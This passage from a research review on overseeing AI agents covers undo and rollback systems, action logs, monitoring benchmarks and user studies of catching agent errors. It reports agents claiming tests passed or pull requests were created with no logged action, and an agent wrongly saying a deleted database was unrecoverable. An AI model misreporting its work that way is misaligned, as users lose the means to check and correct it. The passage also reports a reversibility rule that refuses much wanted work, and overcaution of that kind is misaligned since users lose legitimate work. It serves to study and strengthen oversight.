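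Zhuang and colleagues then switched off parts of the system. When it restored only the agent's context, the files no longer matched that context, and the success rate was 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for agents with no rollback. When it restored only the files, the rate was 65.9%. When it restored both but left out the note, the rate was 51.2%, probably because agents repeated their mistakes.

These results probably overstate how much rollback would help an ordinary user, because the checklist showed when something had gone wrong. An agent that archives the wrong message usually gets no such signal. AgentRewind also restores only the working folder, and even there it skips Git's own records, secrets and .env files (which often contain passwords and settings), so it can't repair the damage if the agent overwrites one of those. Connecting the system to a new agent program took 150 to 300 lines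 of code.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 95 failed runs. According to its classifications, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again, which is the problem AgentRewind's note addresses. Most of the runs came from question-answering tasks, in which agents change little beyond their own state, so the share of failures that restoring this state would fix could well be lower for agents that send messages and buy things.

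### Compensating actions in reverse order

Database engineers use a method called the saga for jobs that span several systems. Zhai and colleagues trace it to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. The developer splits the job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

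Suppose an agent books a flight, books a hotel for the arrival date and emails the itinerary to a client, and then finds that the meeting has moved. It works backwards, telling the client to disregard the itinerary, then cancelling the hotel, then the flight. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent created a folder and moved a contract into it, it should move the contract out before deleting the folder. As printed, Zhai and colleagues' algorithm goes through the steps from earliest to latest, so it would delete the folder first.

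After the saga has cancelled the bookings, the client has still received two emails and the airline may have kept a fee. A compensating action can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses to cancel. The software therefore has to record which compensations succeeded and notify someone of the rest.

Kang and colleagues describe two systems that bring this approach to language-model agents. SagaLLM uses a language model to generate the compensating actions while it sets up the job. Developers don't have to write them, but if the model misinterprets the job, it may also get the remedies wrong. STRATUS carries out each attempted repair as a transaction, saving a checkpoint and keeping a stack of the actions taken. An "undo agent" reverses those actions if a measure of severity indicates that the repair should not stand. Any damage that this measure does not detect will remain.

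Before an action runs, POLAR looks for a sequence that would reverse it, and refuses the action if none scores at least 0.80. Kang and colleagues compared it with a simplified saga system on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Across six models and three settings, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations and the saga system in 7. Both helped mainly weaker models in the airline setting and often hurt stronger ones. In the shop, for instance, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with POLAR and to 0.211 with the saga system. Kang and colleagues caution that the task score does not measure prevented harm, so a refusal that lowers the score could still be the right decision. But the drop suggests that a rule based on reversibility alone blocks much of the work the user wants.

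Undo can also help when the agent has made no mistake but the user has changed their mind. Zhai and colleagues designed a method that finds the earliest action in conflict with the new instruction, reverses everything from that point on, and makes a new plan. In simulated event, travel and publishing tasks, it discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A language model that judged the results gave them similar marks, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The method used more computing, about 137,000 tokens (units of text) per run compared with about 117,000 for starting over. The low number of discarded actions also implies that the new instructions usually came right after the action they contradicted, so a user who speaks up an hour later will lose more.

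### Delaying the effect

Software can also delay an action so that the user has time to cancel it without loss, even if it would be irreversible once carried out. A mail program can save a reply as a draft, hold it in a queue for some minutes before sending, or move a deleted message to a trash folder. The program records the action, shows it as pending, and carries it out when the user releases it or the deadline passes. Dong and colleagues list such deferred outputs among the remedies for effects that their checkpoints cannot reverse, and Zhai and colleagues suggest rearranging work to postpone irreversible steps.

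How much a delay helps depends on how often the user checks the log. Suppose errors occur at random times and the user reads the log once a day. If outgoing messages are held for 15 minutes, the user has a chance to stop only about 1% of the bad ones. A trash folder that keeps mail for 30 days leaves time to recover every wrongly deleted message, if the user recognises the mistake.

Delaying actions can also cause problems. A reply held for an hour may arrive too late to be useful. An agent that needs a booking number for its next step cannot continue while the booking is in a queue. If it goes ahead assuming the booking will succeed, a cancellation disrupts the later steps too. Delay therefore suits actions at the end of a job, such as sending the finished report, better than actions in the middle.

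### One transfer, two payments

Restoring a session can itself cause harm if the agent has already done something outside it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe a case in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The software saves a checkpoint of the session.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and asks the bank to transfer the money. The bank pays and stores the number.
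3. A later step crashes, and the software restores the session to the checkpoint. The transfer disappears from the agent's context but not from the bank's books.
4. The agent follows the user's instruction again and makes up a new reference number.
5. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so it pays another $500.

The reference number is meant to prevent this. A conventional program that retries a payment sends the same number again, and the bank recognises the repeat. But a language model writes the request again from scratch, and details may differ. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even with the model's randomness set to zero, because of rounding differences in the hardware. The restored agent has a record of only one transfer, so it would probably report only one. An action log would contain both if the software kept it outside the checkpoint.

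Zheng and colleagues reproduced the fault using Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The bank paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the trials show that the fault occurs reliably under those conditions but don't measure how often the conditions arise in everyday use. Someone who would gain from a second payment might also try to trigger the fault on purpose.

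A lost reply can cause the same uncertainty without any rollback. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from faults, gives the example of a payment service that charges the customer but whose reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it gives up, it may report a failure that did not happen. The benchmark contains 36 jobs and 36 fault scenarios from eight business domains. It separates an agent's ability to do a job from its ability to recover when something goes wrong halfway.

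The simplest protection against duplicate payments is for the surrounding software to create one reference number for each intended payment and store it where a restore cannot erase it. The agent could also check the account before trying again. AgentRewind avoids part of the problem because it restores the steps before the checkpoint from a record instead of running them again, but a payment made after the checkpoint could still be repeated.

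Zheng and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which is to log every irreversible call and keep that log through a restore. When the agent makes a new call, a second language model compares it with the log. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the software returns the old answer without acting. If it differs, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They have not yet tested this remedy. It could fail if a user owes Bob $500 twice, once for rent and once for a deposit, and the second model mistakes the later payment for a repeat.

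Zheng and colleagues found reports of problems with side effects in all 12 agent frameworks and products they examined. They counted at least 45 reports, including emails sent again and customers charged more than once. There were at least eight for LangGraph, six for OpenClaw, five each for CrewAI and Claude Code, four each for Google ADK and Cursor, three each for AutoGen, OpenAI Agents and n8n, two for LiveKit, and one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI. These counts are not failure rates, since popular products attract more reports. Some of the faults also involved no restore, such as when Claude Code users reported that a tool ran twice after they had approved it. But none of the 12 enforced a guarantee that an external action happens exactly once.

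### How much today's systems cover

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback in agents. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works they classified, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include three kinds of rollback: reverting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect in the outside world. They think this total probably undercounts work on the first kind and almost certainly overcounts work on the last. Their collection covers research on agents with lasting memory, and they do not claim it is complete, so the 6% does not describe the products on sale.

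The methods tested so far differ in what they restore on the user's own machine, but none of them reaches beyond it:

| | Git reset | AgentRewind | DeltaBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files, edited directly or by a shell command | Yes, if Git tracks them | Yes, apart from excluded files such as .env | Yes |
| Files outside the project | No | No | No |
| Memory of running programs | No | No | Yes |
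| Records in a remote database | No | No | No |
| Sent messages and payments | No | No | No |

If a database stores its data in the project folder, AgentRewind could restore the data file, but a database program that is still running may hold newer records in memory and write them back to the file. For remote databases, Dong and colleagues conclude that the service has to support rollback, for example by offering transactions that a client can cancel.

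Some commercial tools have the same limits. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google's documentation for ADK, its toolkit for building agents, warns that the rewind function cannot undo external side effects. Undo can also reverse too much. Users of Cursor, a programming tool, reported that undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of other agents. Restoring a whole folder could likewise erase edits the user made there since the checkpoint.

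### What an honest undo button would report

A button labelled simply "Undo" can lead people to believe that everything is back as it was. After the failed business trip, a more honest message might read:

> Undo restored 14 files to their state at 10:42. An email to the client and a hotel booking are still in effect, and the booking is free to cancel until 18:00. The status of a $500 payment is unknown because the bank did not reply. The agent is paused because continuing could repeat the payment.

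This slightly extends Bhatia and Neuman's proposed summary by adding a category for actions with unknown outcomes and giving the available remedy and deadline for each remaining effect.

The surrounding software has to write this message from the action log, because the restored agent no longer has the relevant steps in its context. It also has to check the result before reporting success. Kang and colleagues stress that a reverse sequence worked out in advance is a hypothesis about recovery, not proof that it will succeed. Even a complete log may record that the agent ran a script without showing what the script sent or deleted. The message should list such a script under "unknown" so that the user knows where to look.

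The user also needs part of this information before pressing the button. If the restore would discard two hours of the agent's good work, or a paragraph the user has just written in the same folder, it may be better to repair the one bad file by hand.

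## Analyses of session records: how much of an agent's work its reports show

Many users learn what an agent did only from its closing message. Researchers can compare these messages with the logs of the same sessions to find out how much of the work the messages cover and whether they are accurate. The comparisons show how much information these users get, but they don't measure d, the chance that a user notices an error in time.

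### Three records of one session

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of a session: the self-report, the action log and the stated plan. The action log in this study lists each tool call with its target. The stated plan is what the model writes about the agent's next steps, either in prose or as entries in a task list.

The log is better evidence than the self-report because the program adds an entry only when it has run something, whereas the model can generate "All tests pass" whether or not any test ran. The self-report may still be right, since the model usually has the results of its tool calls in its context. But if the model has misinterpreted the task, the same mistake can affect both the work and the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that research on trust in automation, including Lee and See's, assumed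 that a designer had built the display that showed people what the machine was doing.

### What 5,851 programming sessions contain

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, about 83% of them from Claude Code. The researchers used a language model to extract the planned steps and the claims from the agents' text. To compare these with the tool calls, they sorted all three into six types of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other.

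They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim) / (all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. An average report therefore mentioned about one action in eleven.

Their second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model read the report and listed the types of action it implied. The researchers scored this list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that match the log with the share of logged actions that the list covers. The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

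One objection is that a summary has to leave out most steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, and note that the median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims. The objection is stronger than they acknowledge, because their method matches each claim to at most one action. "I renamed the function in all 20 files" would count as mentioning one action, even if it accurately described twenty. With 59 actions and four claims, omission cannot fall below 0.932, and a report that correctly listed four actions would score an F1 of only 0.127. Both results therefore mainly reflect how short the reports are, and they don't show that agents hide anything.

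The risk of harm from an incomplete report depends on which actions it omits. A user doesn't need a list of the forty files an agent read, but does need to know that it deleted a folder. In SWE-chat, 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents or overwrite a project's shared history. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not report how often the agents mentioned these calls, although that figure would be more informative about risk than an average over all actions.

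A sparse report is also a weak sign that developers will later change or remove lines the agent wrote, since the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they did.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often changed course, abandoning 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined whether the agents' self-reports then followed the plan or the work. They measured divergence as the share of planned steps that were missing from the log or out of order there. They compared this with a "repair index", which is the share of the report's steps that appear in order in the plan minus the share that appear in order in the log.

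Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads another file, but doesn't run the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If the agent then reports an edit and a test run, all of the reported steps are in the plan and half are in the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

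In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (rank correlation 0.548), and in the sessions with the most divergence, reports did resemble the plan more.

Part of this correlation comes from how the index is calculated. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, and the index cannot be positive. The highest possible value of the index rises with divergence. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but this doesn't remove the effect. The positive values at high divergence are more convincing, because the index could also have been zero or negative there. A report with four claims can produce only a few different values, though.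 Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that the result doesn't show an intention to mislead or that reports are wrong about outcomes.

If the drift is real, it weakens a check that users may naturally make, which is to compare the agent's report with the plan they approved. They may take a match as confirmation, although the model wrote both. However, departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to later change the lines of code the agent wrote when it departed from its plan.

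### Claims with no action behind them

A false claim can do more damage than an omission, because it gives the user a reason not to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand, and print these five examples (a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a set of code changes):

| Claim in the self-report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and searches of test files, but no test run | Unsupported |
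| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspection of an automated build, but no command to create a pull request | Unsupported |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | A command that posts a review comment | Supported |

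About a third of the claims in the reports concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug or passing tests. Users most need to check these claims, but a list of actions often can't confirm them directly. Some claims gave a number, such as 39 modified files, that nothing in the log could confirm. A false claim can also discourage recovery, as when Replit's programming agent wrongly reported that a deleted database could not be restored.

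The rate of unsupported claims remains unknown. Simple rules matched some claims to the log, and a language model judged most of the rest, which gave an overall rate of 35.3% unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, while the human coding found support for 36%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The hand-coded figures can't replace it, because the researchers sampled only claims that the rules had failed to settle and selected them by type of verdict.

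### Can software find what the report leaves out?

A short report has to leave things out, so a second program could read the whole record and pick out the choices the user should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models do this. It has three parts with 100 tasks each.

The part closest to everyday use, FeedbackTrace, consists of real SWE-chat sessions in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had decided. For example, an agent might write a cleanup routine that deletes saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitoring model reads the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. The eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when given the plain history. Sun and colleagues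 also tried grouping each request with the actions and responses that followed it, which raised the range to 37–61%. Two other language models scored how correctly the decision was described, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores ranged from 0.258 to 0.513 with the plain history and from 0.280 to 0.518 with the grouped one. One of the scoring models consistently gave lower scores than the other, so the exact values are less certain than the citation rates.

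SilentSwap tests whether monitors notice when a program no longer does what its documentation describes. The researchers made five changes to each program so that it no longer matched its documentation, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one, and confirmed that its existing tests still passed. A report that all tests pass can therefore be true even when the program does the wrong thing. A monitor scored 1 for describing all five changes correctly, 0.5 for four, and 0 for fewer. With the grouped evidence, average scores ranged from 0.155 to 0.730.

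For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions and asked the monitors to find places where the code reflected a choice that the description left open. The models scored between 0.123 and 0.494 with ordinary access to the code and between 0.218 and 0.558 with the grouped evidence.

The main FeedbackTrace test is easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the instructions state that every session contains a decision worth raising. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without. With the grouped evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without. Kimi K3 flagged 58% and 30%, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%.

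If one session in ten contains a decision the user should check, then in 100 sessions GLM-5.3 would raise about five justified alerts and 14 false ones, and miss about five decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss hardly any decisions but would raise about 76 false alerts. A user who gets an alert in almost every session will probably soon ignore the alerts, much as Mitchell and colleagues expect with repeated approval requests.

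More complete logs would not have prevented these monitors' mistakes. When Sun and colleagues examined the same three models' failures on FeedbackTrace, they found the relevant evidence in the input every time. Longer sessions were harder for the models, whose average citation rate on the plain history fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third. The benchmark may overstate the monitors' performance, because it includes only decisions that users noticed and objected to. Decisions that users missed may be harder for software to find too.

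Sun and colleagues also connected their review method to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and ran five research tasks, each once with the review and once without. In one task, Codex without the review reported that its checks of an online service had passed, although the program had reused a stored response and made no live request. With the review, Codex stated that the live connection remained unverified. The researchers chose tasks that reproduced known problems, so these single runs illustrate what a review can catch, but not how often it would.

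### Linking each claim to its evidence

Instead of asking a monitor for a verdict, an interface can help the user check a claim directly. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a program that runs beside Codex and builds a map from the agent's claims to the records behind them. It works in three stages:

1. Fixed rules turn the session transcript into a list of messages, tool calls, results and other events.
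2. A language model groups these into steps, such as a command with its output, and groups the steps into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result.
3. The model adds labelled links. For example, a command "produces" a file, a test run "checks" a change, and a finding "supports" a claim.

A reviewer can select a claim, follow its links backwards, and open the original file or command output. For the false "All tests pass" in the table, the reviewer would look for a test run and find only searches through test files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could automate part of this by marking every outcome claim that no logged action checked. They also mention related tools, including HANSEL, which extracts evidence from web agents' records, and TRACER, which ties each claim to a tool result as the model writes it.

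The links are the weak point. Kim and colleagues separate the captured records from the structure that a model has built over them, which is an interpretation. A model that gives agents too much credit, like the judge in the SWE-chat study, could add a "supports" link where the evidence supports nothing, and the link might discourage the user from opening the record. Links should also distinguish influence from support. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. Experiments with users are needed to find out whether such displays help people catch errors.

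### What a log needs to count as evidence

A user can conclude from a log that an agent never did something, such as run the tests, only if the log would have recorded that action. Kim and colleagues warn that hooks, the points at which Codex notifies LEDGER of an event, may miss some tool calls. LEDGER therefore also keeps a copy of the full transcript and marks any entries it can't interpret. A log can also be incomplete if sub-agents' actions are recorded separately or not at all.

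The log must also be independent of the agent, because an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit a log file stored there. The surrounding program should write the log somewhere the agent has no permission to change. If the program records only the model's description of a call, such as "cleaned up temporary files", the entry is still a self-report, so the program should store the command it ran and the files that command was meant to affect.

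Others, including the company that runs the agent, may also have reasons to alter a log. One protection is to give each entry a short code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code, so that changing an old entry makes all the later codes wrong. But whoever holds the whole log could recalculate every code, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest one. Such protection seems rare. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and found few that reported any way to detect changes.

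A log entry should record the result as well as the attempt. When preparing FeedbackTrace, Sun and colleagues counted an action as completed only if the record contained a successful result. A payment request followed by a timeout proves only that the agent tried to pay. Even a successful result can mislead if the log does not show where the result came from, as with the stored response in the Codex example.

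Finally, the log has to be readable. A typical SWE-chat session contains 59 tool calls, many of them commands that only a programmer would understand. Leaving out entries makes a log easier to read but less complete. It is better to keep every entry and show the user a shorter view that lists deletions, payments and sent messages first and links each line to the full entry.

### Who keeps the log

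People other than the user may also need a log. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, consider what regulators, investigators and other companies need to know about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They propose three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Monitoring can stop an action without storing anything, but it catches only problems that are recognisable at once. Logs let investigators trace harm afterwards and connect it to particular user choices.

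Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose services it uses should keep logs. The company running the agent can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The service companies see only the requests sent to them, but they know more about the effects. In the double payment to Bob, for example, the bank's records would show both transfers even if the agent's context contained only one. Two logs kept by different companies are also harder to falsify than one. This arrangement does not cover people who run an agent on their own hardware, since there might be no company that holds a log.

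*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that without visibility, consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities. If so, logs, like undo, could lead people to delegate more, which could offset some of the reduction in harm.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention protecting the logs against alteration.

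The requirement does not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives 2 August 2028. An agent that sorts someone's private mail would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications probably would.

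A system that satisfies the wording of Article 12 of the EU AI Act may still not record why human oversight failed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient, because many serious failures arise from how people and systems share the work. For example, a log might show that a manager approved a rejection letter, but not what the approval prompt displayed or whether the manager opened the application.

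### The privacy cost

A detailed log of an agent's actions also reveals a lot about its user. If the mail agent records the sender, subject and text of each of the 1,840 messages it archives, the log becomes a second copy of much of the mailbox, including the words of people who never agreed to use the agent. LEDGER copies the session transcript unchanged, so a password in a command's output would be copied too.

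Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, companies and governments could use the logs for surveillance. This might be easier than watching people directly, because much of the activity passes through the few companies that run the agents. Logs can also count as personal data under European law. Some providers already offer business customers services without logging, or let them delete logs after a certain time. But harm may be discovered only months later, and Chan and colleagues note that investigators may need an agent's logs long after it has stopped running.

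They recommend limiting how much data is collected, according to the risk of the activity, and how much of it each party can access. A regulator studying how often agents make payments may need only totals, while someone investigating a particular theft may need named records and should have to justify the request. For the mailbox, the program could store a message's identifier and the action taken, and leave the text in the mailbox. This works for archived mail, but once a message has been permanently deleted, the user can't tell from the log what was lost.

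## Experiments with action logs and status displays: do people find the errors?

Researchers estimate d, the chance that a user notices an error, by showing participants agent runs with known errors and recording which ones they catch. In the experiments below, participants caught between 39% and 65% of the errors, although most knew they were supposed to look for them. Some displays also made people more confident in their judgements without improving them.

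### Reviewing a trace while busy

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and edits files. Its trace contains the plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time:

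| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these are not typical failure rates for the agent. They measure how often the person and the agent together got a task wrong, when the person could edit the plan or take over the browser, so they don't show how often people detected the agent's errors.

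In the one failure with the pizza, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this text a log, but if the model wrote it, it was a self-report in the sense used here. A real action log might not have helped either if it recorded only the click on "add to cart", because the participant needed to look at the cart itself.

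In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer, so d was 0.5 for this error but the share of harm averted was zero. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, and an action log has no entry for a box the agent didn't tick.

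Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and several didn't follow up on their doubts. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This is better evidence of reliance than of trust, because the participant had just given a reason for doubt.

People can also miss errors when the details are hidden. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a participant who had not switched on previews of the agent's actions and did not realise that it had put four croissants in the cart. Most participants in that study relied mainly on the agent's written reasoning.

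### Three ways to summarise a run

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from phrases to marked screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked. It then listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum membership would not cover guests.

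Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct. They could always open the full trace as well.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

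The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done better partly because its errors were easier to find. Participants also spent about a third longer on the specification and opened the full trace more often than with the other two displays. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer, though the study did not test whether it was.

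### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Checking the process does catch some errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child, as the task required. But this check works only when the error is in the plan. If an agent opens the right page and misreads the price, its flowchart looks the same as if it had read the price correctly.

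Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its steps look sensible in 95% of its correct runs and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps should then raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 71%. Language models are good at writing sensible plans, so in practice too, a sensible plan is probably weak evidence that the answer is correct.

The mere presence of evidence also persuaded participants. One accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open every screenshot when a claim had several. The specification display had an advantage here because it showed what the agent could not find. One participant said the other two displays had suggested confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

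A much larger experiment on AI advice had a similar result. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, showed some of their 752 participants the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. Both short and long versions increased trust and agreement, and participants made less use of relevant information that only they had. The AI only gave advice, but users of agents often have such information too. For example, the owner of a mailbox may know that a hearing is coming up, but could overlook this when reading a well-argued case for archiving the housing association's bulletin.

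### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely.

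The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
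| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. So the new display saved time but did not help people find more errors.

The new display also made participants' confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new display, the averages were about the same (4.71 and 4.82). This resembles a loss of what Lee and See call resolution. It could increase harm if confident users act on wrong answers that they would otherwise have rechecked,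 but the study did not track what participants did after their judgements.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the highly visible green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident [with] the check mark". The researchers had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own trace. The ticks therefore looked like independent status indicators but only repeated the agent's self-report, and a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met still got a tick.

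With only twelve participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so a large improvement is still possible. The interval for participants' confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero, and the interval for time includes zero. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

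### Defects behind a passing check

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on status indicators. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used an agent to write short functions, such as one that adds up what each club member owes. They then ran automatic checks, which the code had to pass before they could hand it over. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

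Each participant completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. In the other two, it contained a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment described the problem.

Participants corrected 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants corrected a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 corrected a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. A single value of d for a log or an indicator would therefore be misleading without a description of the users and the errors.

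In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had corrected the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between three measures. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and corrected the defect. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

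| Stage reached | Out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28.

The largest loss comes between the first two stages. Participants nearly always did some extra checking, but it was often generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. The billing defect shows why generic checks fail. Tests with an ordinary charge or a cancelled charge give the right total. Only a charge followed by a refund reveals the error, because the total should be zero and isn't, so a person has to think of refunds to run that test. In five other cases, participants had produced the evidence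 but did not realise what it meant.

Recording whether users open an action log also measures only behavioural oversight, because a user can scroll through every entry without asking whether any of the archived messages mattered.

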